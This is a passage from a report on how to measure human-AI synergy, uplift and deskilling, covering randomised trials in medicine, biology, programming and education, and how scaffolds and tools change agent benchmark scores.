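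Members of the public can do worse with an AI model than the model does alone, and worse than people without it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the three models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better, so uplift on this measure was negative. The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Users then omitted many of the correct suggestions from their final answers.

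All three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But the trial also raises a doubt about what "AI alone" means. In that condition, the researchers gave each model the complete scenario, which doctors had written, and the kidney specialists' cases were similarly tidy. An AI-alone score from such a case overstates what the AI could do with only a real patient to talk to, because a patient's first message, unlike the case, isn't written by someone who knows what is relevant and includes all of it.

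Synergy does occur in some settings. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a product each period without knowing future demand. A conventional ordering algorithm supplied recommendations in every condition, so the human baseline was a person with that algorithm. The scores below are a normalised measure of profit.

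| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Person, with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, with the language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from the person | 0.464 |

When the person made the final decision, uplift was 0.068 and synergy 0.052. When the same people could only give the model strategic guidance every four periods, the pair did slightly worse than the model alone. The people helped most when the model got the situation wrong, for instance by failing to detect a lost order, and someone who steps in only occasionally will often be too late to correct such errors.

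An average of this kind can hide a lack of synergy. If weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it, the group's average can exceed both solo averages even though no individual beats the better of their own score and the AI's. Ideally, a study would compare each person's results with and without the AI on the same problem, but a person who has already played a game can't play it afresh. Baek and colleagues show that comparing two groups, one with the AI and one without, is enough to set a lower limit on the share of people who achieve synergy. Suppose the AI alone earns 0.5, while 80 per cent of people with the AI and 30 per cent of people without it earn more than 0.5. Even if everyone who can pass 0.5 alone also passes it with the AI, at least another 50 per cent of people must pass it only with the AI, and these people beat both their own solo score and the AI's. In the real data,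 at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants did so, depending on the game.

### How much synergy was available

A pair can miss out on synergy because there was little to be had or because it wasted what there was. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, separate these explanations by counting errors case by case. In their example of 25 decisions, the AI alone gets 13 wrong and the person alone 15, including 5 that both get wrong. The complementarity potential is the number of errors that the better partner makes alone, here 13, and it has two parts:

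- The inherent potential is 8, the cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. The pair could fix them by picking the right partner's answer.
- The collaborative potential is 5, the cases that both get wrong. The pair can fix them only by working out an answer that neither had alone.

If the pair makes 9 errors, it has avoided 13 − 9 = 4 of the possible 13, or 31 per cent. Hemmer and colleagues call this reduction in errors the complementarity effect, and it is the same quantity as synergy. The measure also works for estimates such as house prices, using the size of each error instead of a count.

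An evaluator who wants to know how a person and an AI reached their joint score has to keep the result for every problem, not just the three totals. Suppose the person alone solves 50 problems, the AI alone solves 70, and the two together solve 80. If both can solve 40 of the same problems, the person can solve 10 that the AI can't, and the pair might have reached 80 by always picking the better of their two answers. If they share only 20, the person can solve 30 that the AI can't, and a pair that gained only 10 over the AI has picked badly. If the AI can solve everything the person can, picking cannot help, and the pair must have solved at least 10 problems that neither could solve alone.

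Inherent potential exists only where the partners make different errors, which can result from different information or different skills. Hemmer and colleagues tested both sources in two experiments. In the first, people estimated house prices with an AI trained on tabular data, and they also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not. In the second, people classified images with one of two AI systems, one of which differed more from them in its strengths. Both kinds of difference increased the inherent potential and the amount of it that pairs realised, and the pairs outperformed both the people and the AI working alone. This suggests that an employer who wants synergy should look for an AI that makes errors on different cases from the staff, even if it isn't the most accurate one available.

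Inherent potential can still overestimate what the pair can achieve, because picking the right answer every time requires knowing which answer is right. In the version with 40 shared problems, only the person can solve another 10 and only the AI can solve another 30. Someone who sees two conflicting answers and knows nothing else should choose the AI's every time, which gives a score of 70 and no synergy. To do better, the pair needs more information, such as a way to check answers or some idea of which kinds of problem the AI tends to get wrong.

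Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, set a more realistic limit. They estimate how well an ideally rational decision-maker could do with one partner's decisions, and then how much better with some additional information V:

value of V = R(D ∪ V) − R(D),

where D stands for the partner's decisions and R for the best average payoff that anyone could achieve by using the information in brackets. If V is the AI's predictions and D the person's decisions, the result is how much the AI could add to what the person already knows. Swapping them gives what the person could add to the AI. In an online experiment, people improved more with an AI whose predictions added more to human decisions by this measure.

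People and AI systems often complement each other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either humans or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors. Combining diagnoses doesn't require a doctor to decide whether to believe the AI. In the kidney trial, by contrast, doctors often didn't use the useful information on the screen.

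People in these studies may have lacked the chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 averages. A typical study had one session of about 30 problems, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was correct. Only 10 of the 74 had any condition with such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, a difference that could still be due to chance. When the AI also explained its advice, the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Without feedback, explanations may make wrong advice more persuasive. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the studies that provided it could explain the difference. The possibility still matters for attribution, because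 the negative averages may partly reflect how people perform in their first half-hour with an unfamiliar system.

### The ability to work with an AI

If people can learn to use an AI well, some should be better at it than others, and this skill may differ from skill at the task itself. An ordinary average can't separate the two, because a high score with an AI may come from a knowledgeable person, a skilful user or an easy set of questions. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, approach this with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. (Other researchers apply such models to agents, to separate a language model from its scaffold.) For person i and question j, the chance of a correct answer is

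alone: P = f(θᵢ − βⱼ)
with the AI: P = f(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ),

where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The person's ability alone is θ, and κ is their ability when they work with the AI. The question's difficulty is β for someone working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty once the AI is available. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50 per cent, and when it is one unit higher the chance is 73 per cent. A person therefore gets more credit for a hard question than for an easy one.

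The data came from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both now long outdated. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o alone 71 per cent and Llama alone 39 per cent. Based on estimates from a statistical model, working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16.

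Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but this report calls them uplift. Adding them to 55.5 gives about 80 per cent with GPT-4o and 72 per cent with Llama. Synergy, measured against the better partner alone, is roughly 9 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Llama, the weaker model, thus had the smaller uplift and the larger synergy. The models' solo scores were 32 points apart, but the gap shrank to about 6 points when people used them, so the solo scores were a poor guide to how much the models would differ in use.

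People with the lowest solo ability gained most from working with an AI, and gains were also largest on the hardest questions. The variance in ability between people was about 59 per cent smaller with an AI than without one, so the standard deviation was roughly a third smaller. This is partly a ceiling effect, since someone who already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve.

People's ability alone and their ability with the AI were related but distinct. A statistical model that gave each person two abilities predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model that gave each person one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 in the main analysis, but 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because three questions are too few to estimate a person's ability well. Even at that correlation,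 the person who does best alone will not always do best with an AI.

Riedl and Weidmann used language models to score each user's prompts for signs that the user had considered what information the AI already had and what it still needed. People with higher scores got better responses from the AI and did better when working with it, but they did not reliably do better alone. The study did not train anyone in this habit, so it can't show that the habit caused the better results. High-scoring prompts may also just be clearer.

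People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which is good evidence that they were not simply copying its answers. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model may fail a question in a fixed test format but solve it in a conversation. If so, the solo test understated the AI's ability.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their approach to an older dataset of 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. The AI gave a recommendation and an explanation, but people couldn't ask it questions. People with the AI did better on average than either people or the AI alone, but all of this gain came from questions the AI got right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two datasets used different tasks and different AI systems, so we can't be sure that the lack of conversation explains the different results.

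Participants in the older dataset also varied greatly in how readily they deferred to the AI. Someone who always defers will look skilled if the AI is usually right on the chosen questions, and unskilled if it isn't. To measure how well a person works with an AI, an evaluator therefore has to include enough questions that the AI gets wrong and report the results on them separately.

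## Giving people an AI and taking it away

People who choose to use an AI may be more capable or more motivated than people who don't, so their better results may have little to do with the AI. A randomised uplift trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing who gets the AI. A removal study then takes the AI away to test whether using it has changed what people can do alone.

### How an uplift trial works

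*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes every step of a laboratory trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, which makes the trial a useful example.

Researchers first decide what will count as success. Active Site registered in advance that its main outcome would be the completion of three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. It also set an easier milestone for each task, because recording only complete success would not distinguish people who nearly finished from those who never started.

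They then recruit people similar to those the decision is about. Active Site wanted to know about untrained people, so it recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Often the right people are unavailable, because real attackers don't volunteer and professionals may cost too much. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies. One had recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

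Practice matters because someone who has never used a chatbot may get little out of one. All of Active Site's participants had four hours of training with language models before they were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups. Four hours is still very little, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought that a novice who failed with an AI today might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

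Experimenters have to make sure that the control group works without the AI. Active Site handed out its own laptops and blocked language models on them and on the network, but left search engines, online textbooks and video sites available. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Finally, assessors judge whether each piece of work succeeded, without knowing which group it came from. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Participants always know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, so their expectations of AI may affect how hard they try.

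### What the control group may use

Suppose that four groups of 100 people with no training in accounting each try to complete a company's tax return.

| What the group may use | Correct returns | Uplift of the new AI over this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 30 |
| A search engine | 20 | 15 |
| An older AI | 30 | 5 |
| The new AI | 35 | |

The new AI performs identically in all three comparisons, but its uplift is 30, 15 or 5 points depending on the comparison. The 30-point figure is of little practical interest, since almost anyone who needs to file a return can search the web. The 15-point figure is useful to a firm that has never used AI, and the 5-point figure to a developer deciding whether to release the new model when the older one is already public.

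Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with this last kind of baseline. Reflection, an AI developer, compared how much its Beam model and another company's model, Kimi K3, helped novices to plan a dangerous biological project on paper. Reflection hid which model each person was using, which researchers can do when they compare two AIs. But the trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. A comparison between two models can't establish that by itself, because two equally helpful models would also produce similar results.

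An older AI is a risky baseline if it is replaced with each release. Suppose a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, and each adds 5 correct returns. No single release looks important, but after six releases, correct returns have doubled from 30 to 60. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem. Keeping a search-engine group in every trial would reveal the total gain, because uplift over that group would have grown from 10 points to 40.

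The documents that participants receive are part of the baseline too. On the one benchmark in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* where AI did not help, both groups received the scientific paper on which the task depended. The control group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent, a statistical tie. The researchers suspect that handing over the paper turned a search problem into a reading exercise. (They had also left a required section out of the instructions, which may have affected the scores.)

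Uplift therefore depends on the AI, the people using it, the task and the baseline. It varied across Anthropic's trials of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one trial, where people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those with the model scored 2.1 times as high as those without it. In another trial of plan drafting the ratio was 1.5, and on a different biological task it was 1.3. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

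Uplift also doesn't measure what the AI could do without the person. If accountants get 95 of 100 tax returns right with or without an AI, a trial would show no uplift, even if the AI alone would also get 95 right and could therefore replace them.

### Novices in biology

Two trials of novices in biology seem to disagree. The computer-based trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The control group could search the web, but without AI summaries. Adjusted accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, between three and four times as high. The paper reports that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio.

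The models alone often outscored novices with AI, in one case by 49 per cent to 25 on the same benchmark. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many subjects, on which novices with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the web.

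In the physical laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

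The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is better evidence against a very large effect, because even the highest plausible effect is well below a tripling.

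Many readers took the gap between the two trials to mean that laboratory work depends on manual skill that no text can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this against the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to make a choice before any bench work, and making it needed only computation. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 had used a choice and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 in 29 (41 per cent), rather than 12 in 56 (21 per cent).

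This puts part of the blame on the models' advice, which was often wrong, rather than on the novices' bench skills. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench even if they had made the right choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what novices could do with current models.

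### Experienced programmers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran its best-known trial at the other end of the skill range, with 16 experienced open-source developers. In early 2025, the developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Each developer served as their own control, so differences in skill mattered much less than in the biology trials. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. This gap is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates to measure uplift.

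A second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said they avoided submitting work that would take them twenty hours but AI only two. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most, and probably underestimated the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour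 to $50, which may have put people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

An average also hides differences between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall, 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who seemed to benefit most. If the missing tasks resemble those that developers expected AI to shorten, leaving them out could lower the overall estimate considerably.

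Better AI may not be the only reason the results changed between the two trials. Both trials measured the gap between working with AI and without it, which could also have widened because the ten returning developers had learned to use AI better or had become slower without it. One developer in the later trial compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

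### Uplift as a standard safety measure

Safety tests of new models usually put fixed questions to the model, ask people to rate its answers, or have testers try to provoke harmful output. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that none of these methods measures whether the output lets anyone do more harm than they could with a search engine. Leading developers have promised to watch for such help, but they use different tasks and scoring, so nobody can compare their results. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to report three scores routinely (people alone, AI alone, and people with AI) and to summarise the danger as a ratio:

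U = score of people with AI ÷ score of people alone.

A ratio U of 5 means that people do five times as well with the AI as without it. If some people succeed with the AI and nobody succeeds without it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has given people a new capability.

The ratio of success with an AI to success without it is easy to understand and has no units, but it exaggerates gains from a low baseline. Suppose an AI raises novices' chance of success at a harmful task from 2 to 8 per cent and a well-funded laboratory's from 60 to 70 per cent. The ratio is 4 for the novices and about 1.2 for the laboratory, although the laboratory gains 10 percentage points and the novices gain 6. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that even modest improvements could matter more for state actors, who already have specialists and equipment,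 and recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

The infinite ratio is also unreliable in small trials. Suppose each group has ten people, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of success with or without the AI. The chance that nobody in the control group succeeds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and the chance that at least one person in the AI group succeeds is about 65 per cent. A useless AI would therefore trigger the warning in roughly 0.35 × 0.65 = 23 per cent of such trials.

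Vaccaro and colleagues accept more false alarms because overlooking a dangerous model would be worse. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example U = 5, at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which reduces false alarms but misses more real effects unless the trial is larger. Vaccaro and colleagues' priority seems right for decisions about safeguards, because a developer can relax those later, while the stricter threshold suits findings that others will build on.

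Existing trials rarely meet either standard. Of the nine evaluations of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four don't state how many people took part, and most of the others had 8 to 25 people per group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants in total.

Larger trials are slow. METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. That cost falls between those of two leading biology benchmarks, which METR puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. But researchers can rerun a benchmark on the next model almost at once, whereas a new trial needs new participants.

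Models also change during a trial. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and its AI group received new ones partway through. The result therefore reflects the effect of access to a changing set of models, not of any single model. Researchers don't always know when a model has changed. While preparing a cybersecurity study, one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests. Developers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available, though that version would be out of date by the end of a long trial.

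METR suggests running thorough trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose using past trials to work out how benchmark scores predict uplift, then estimating uplift for each new model from its scores. At two trials a year, though, collecting enough data for a formula that uses several benchmarks would take a long time. The Active Site trial also found far less uplift than experts had expected from the models' benchmark scores. METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, and it would not be safe for a model that anyone can download and keep.

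### When the AI's advice is wrong

An uplift trial averages the effects of the AI's good and bad advice. Joint Activity Testing separates these effects by measuring people's performance on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by the researchers who developed the method, describes a test with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's data, or with both.

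The researchers scored participants on how much more concern they showed for emergencies than for other patients. Scores were 53 to 67 per cent higher than without AI when participants saw the AI's most accurate predictions, and 96 to 120 per cent lower when they saw its most misleading ones. A drop of 100 per cent means that participants no longer distinguished the two kinds of patient, and a larger drop means that they worried more about patients who were not in danger. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference.

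How bad this would be in a hospital depends on how often the AI is misleading. As a rough illustration, if each good prediction brings a gain of 60 per cent and each bad one a loss of 108 per cent, ignoring everything in between, the average effect is positive as long as fewer than about 36 per cent of predictions are bad (0.64 × 60 is roughly 0.36 × 108). A hospital where 10 per cent of predictions were bad would therefore measure a substantial average gain, even though its nurses badly misjudged a tenth of their patients.

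Some of the misleading predictions were about cases that nurses found easy without AI. The nurses and the AI had complementary strengths, so there was inherent potential for synergy in Hemmer and colleagues' sense. The nurses couldn't realise this potential because they did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would not have revealed this.

Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm, and its developers concede that no set of cases covers every situation. It also measures only how people react to an AI's errors during a short session. Finding out whether months of reliance make people worse at noticing errors would take a longer study.

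### After the AI is gone

In a removal study, researchers test people before giving them the AI, while they use it, and after taking it away. In the earlier notation for the extender's removal clause, the scores are a₀, s and a₁. A comparison group that never gets the AI takes the same tests, because people also forget things and improve with practice. The questions have to be new each time but equally hard.

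As in the translator example, comparing a₁ with a₀ shows whether people have kept, lost or gained skill, once researchers allow for any change in the comparison group. The score s could be the same in all three cases, so researchers can't distinguish them if the trial ends while people still have the AI.

A trial that starts too late has a different problem. Suppose a hospital has used an AI for years and now compares its doctors' work with and without it. It measures s − a₁, whereas the AI's real contribution is s − a₀. The two are related by

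s − a₁ = (s − a₀) + (a₀ − a₁).

The last term is the skill that the doctors have lost. The more the AI has weakened them, the more helpful it appears.

Colonoscopy may be a real case. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI for spotting polyps. They looked at the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

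| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the centres introduced it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, afterwards | 734 | 25.3% |

Someone who saw only the later period would conclude that the AI raised detection by 2.9 points. But detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than in the doctors' earlier work. Both differences could be due to chance, but the 6-point fall in unaided detection was statistically significant.

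The fall does not prove that doctors lost skill. In the later period, the examination date determined whether doctors used the AI, so examinations with and without it are fairly comparable. No such procedure separated the earlier period from the later one. The patients may have differed, and the doctors were busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period against 795 in the earlier one. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the AI. It is a good reason to run a proper removal trial, but randomising only after people have come to rely on an AI doesn't give a clean baseline.

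Experiments on learning come closer to the full design. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with no AI. The tutoring version used hints from teachers and avoided giving away answers. During practice, students did 48 per cent better with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent better with the tutor than students without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse, and those who had used the tutor did about as well.

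Both versions ran on the same language model, so the model alone does not explain the harm. The students failed to acquire a skill that their classmates picked up from the same lessons, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost one they already had. Without the comparison group, the students might have seemed to be learning slowly.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science tasks outside their expertise. Consultants with access to ChatGPT and training in its use scored higher than the control group on all three tasks. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks alone, so the consultants were doing more than passing on its answers. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that they did better than the control group, though there was no apparent harm either. Wiles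 and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which supports the body only while someone wears it. An employer who promoted these consultants for their assisted work would be judging the combination of consultant and ChatGPT.

Evidence that people gain skill is mixed. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on two studies of AI tutors. One found tentative evidence that a little mathematics practice with AI may help struggling pupils aged about 11 to 14. The other, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues), was a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. Students may therefore have learned less because they took part less, not because the tutor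 taught them badly. Final grades also measure skill less directly than an exam without AI, since they can include coursework.

The number of such trials is growing quickly. Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies of AI in education in November, up from 20 in March, but cautioned against generalising from them across American schools.

### Lost skill or redistributed skill

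Someone who will always have the AI may not mind being worse without it, just as few people worry that they can no longer do long division quickly. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, builds on this idea with a theory that an AI that adapts to a user over a long period can become part of that user's thinking. If it does, a fall in the person's solo score may mean only that the ability has moved. Zhao calls this externalisation, but we call it "redistribution" to avoid confusion with externalised systems, to which a user hands over a task.

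Zhao proposes a way to distinguish redistribution from deskilling. If ability has only been redistributed, the person and the AI together should do at least as well as the person alone did at the start. If the person has lost skill, both the person and the pair will get worse at novel problems. Testing the person alone after the AI is taken away is therefore not enough, because a low score is consistent with both explanations.

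Evaluators use novel problems because an AI can hide a loss of ability on familiar ones. Suppose a translator has used a program for two years, and an evaluator tests the two together on 100 passages of the usual kind and 100 of a kind new to both.

| | Usual passages | Novel passages |
|---|---|---|
| Translator alone, before | 80 | 60 |
| Translator alone, after two years | 74 | 45 |
| Translator with the program, after two years | 90 | 50 |

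On the usual passages, the pair scores 10 points higher than the translator originally did alone, so the 6 lost points look like harmless redistribution. On the novel passages, the pair scores 10 points lower than the translator originally did alone, because the program makes more mistakes there and the translator no longer catches them.

This test is hard to run. The evaluator needs the translator's original score on novel passages, which nobody can collect two years later. The passages must also be new to the program, and a problem unfamiliar to a person may well have been in a model's training data. The colonoscopy figures are also inconclusive. Detection with AI was below the doctors' original rate, which counts against redistribution, but the difference could be due to chance and the cases were routine.

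A pair can also pass Zhao's test when the person contributes nothing. If the program alone could translate 95 of the novel passages, a translator who had forgotten the language could accept every sentence and the pair would still beat the original 60. It would be odd to say that the translator's ability had been redistributed across the pair when all of it was now in the program. Zhao's full theory has further requirements, including evidence that the person and AI have adapted to each other and that removing this AI lowers performance more than switching to an equivalent one. An evaluator could check the last condition by giving some people a different program instead of none. If they did just as well with it, they would depend on having a capable program rather than on this particular one.

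Zhao also recommends periodically testing how well users perform on their own, which matters most where people must sometimes manage without the AI. The first test should take place before anyone starts using the AI.

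## Language model, tools and scaffold

When a language model repairs software using a file search and a code interpreter, the model, like the translator, is the extendee, and its tools and scaffold extend it.

A tool's benefit is in one way easier to measure for a language model than for a person. A translator who works with a program for months may learn from it or come to depend on it, but running a language model doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output. If an evaluator disconnects a calculator after a thousand problems, the model is as good at arithmetic as it was before the first. The difference between its scores with and without the calculator is therefore the calculator's whole benefit to that model, with no need to adjust for learning or lost skill.

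A language model only produces text, and a scaffold must act on that text to change a computer file. The model therefore can't be scored alone on a task such as repairing software. Each score is for the model in a particular scaffold, though some scaffolds are very simple.

### A scaffold at work on one coding task

In SWE-bench, the agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and has to write a patch (a change to the code) that makes a set of hidden tests pass. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six responsibilities, listed in the left-hand column below. The other columns give an invented example in which a calendar function returns the wrong date in leap years.

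| Responsibility | In the leap-year task | In a cruder scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Runs the model's search for "leap" and returns the 20 most relevant lines | Returns all 900 matching lines |
| Context | Summarises earlier steps when the record gets too long | Deletes the oldest text, including the bug report |
| Control | Ends the run after 200 steps | Ends the run after 20 steps |
| Action | Accepts an edit to a single line | Makes the model rewrite the whole file |
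| State | Saves the code before each edit | Keeps only the latest version, so a bad edit is permanent |
| Verification | Runs the project's existing tests and shows the model any failures | Submits the first patch |

The model writes every line of the patch in either scaffold, but in the cruder one it may never find the faulty line, or may run out of steps just after finding it.

Failures of this second kind seem to be common. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. For two of the four kinds of task, they measured separately how often an agent gave any answer and how good its answers were. With the same model, the share of runs that ended in an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On questions the model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One scaffold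 hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, and a zero from such a run is weak evidence that the model can't do the calculation.

### With and without a tool

An evaluator can find out what a single tool contributes by removing it and leaving everything else in place. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold for this purpose and tested two models in it. Its planning tool shows the model a list of finished and unfinished steps. On one group of browser tasks, which used hospital and insurance websites, removing this tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 18 per cent to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B scored 44 per cent with or without it. The tool's contribution therefore depends on the model, so an evaluator can't subtract the same amount from every model's score.

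Tools can also hinder a model. Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B found the right tool but then called it in a form that the scaffold rejected, and the model used three times as much text to reach the same score. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent when its developers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

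Developers' announcements usually give one figure per benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. According to an EconoTimes report of October 2026, the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded that score with a "Provider Adapter" and 62.7 per cent with its own standard scaffold. The model was set to maximum reasoning effort for the lower score, so too little reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap. Both figures are correct, and a buyer who can use the adapter may reasonably care only about the higher one. But anyone who compares it with a rival's score from the standard scaffold will credit the model with up to 37 points that it earned only with the adapter.

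### The dispute over how much scaffolds matter

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable. They cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds. On a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent in the SWE-agent scaffold and 34 per cent in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46 and 12 per cent respectively.

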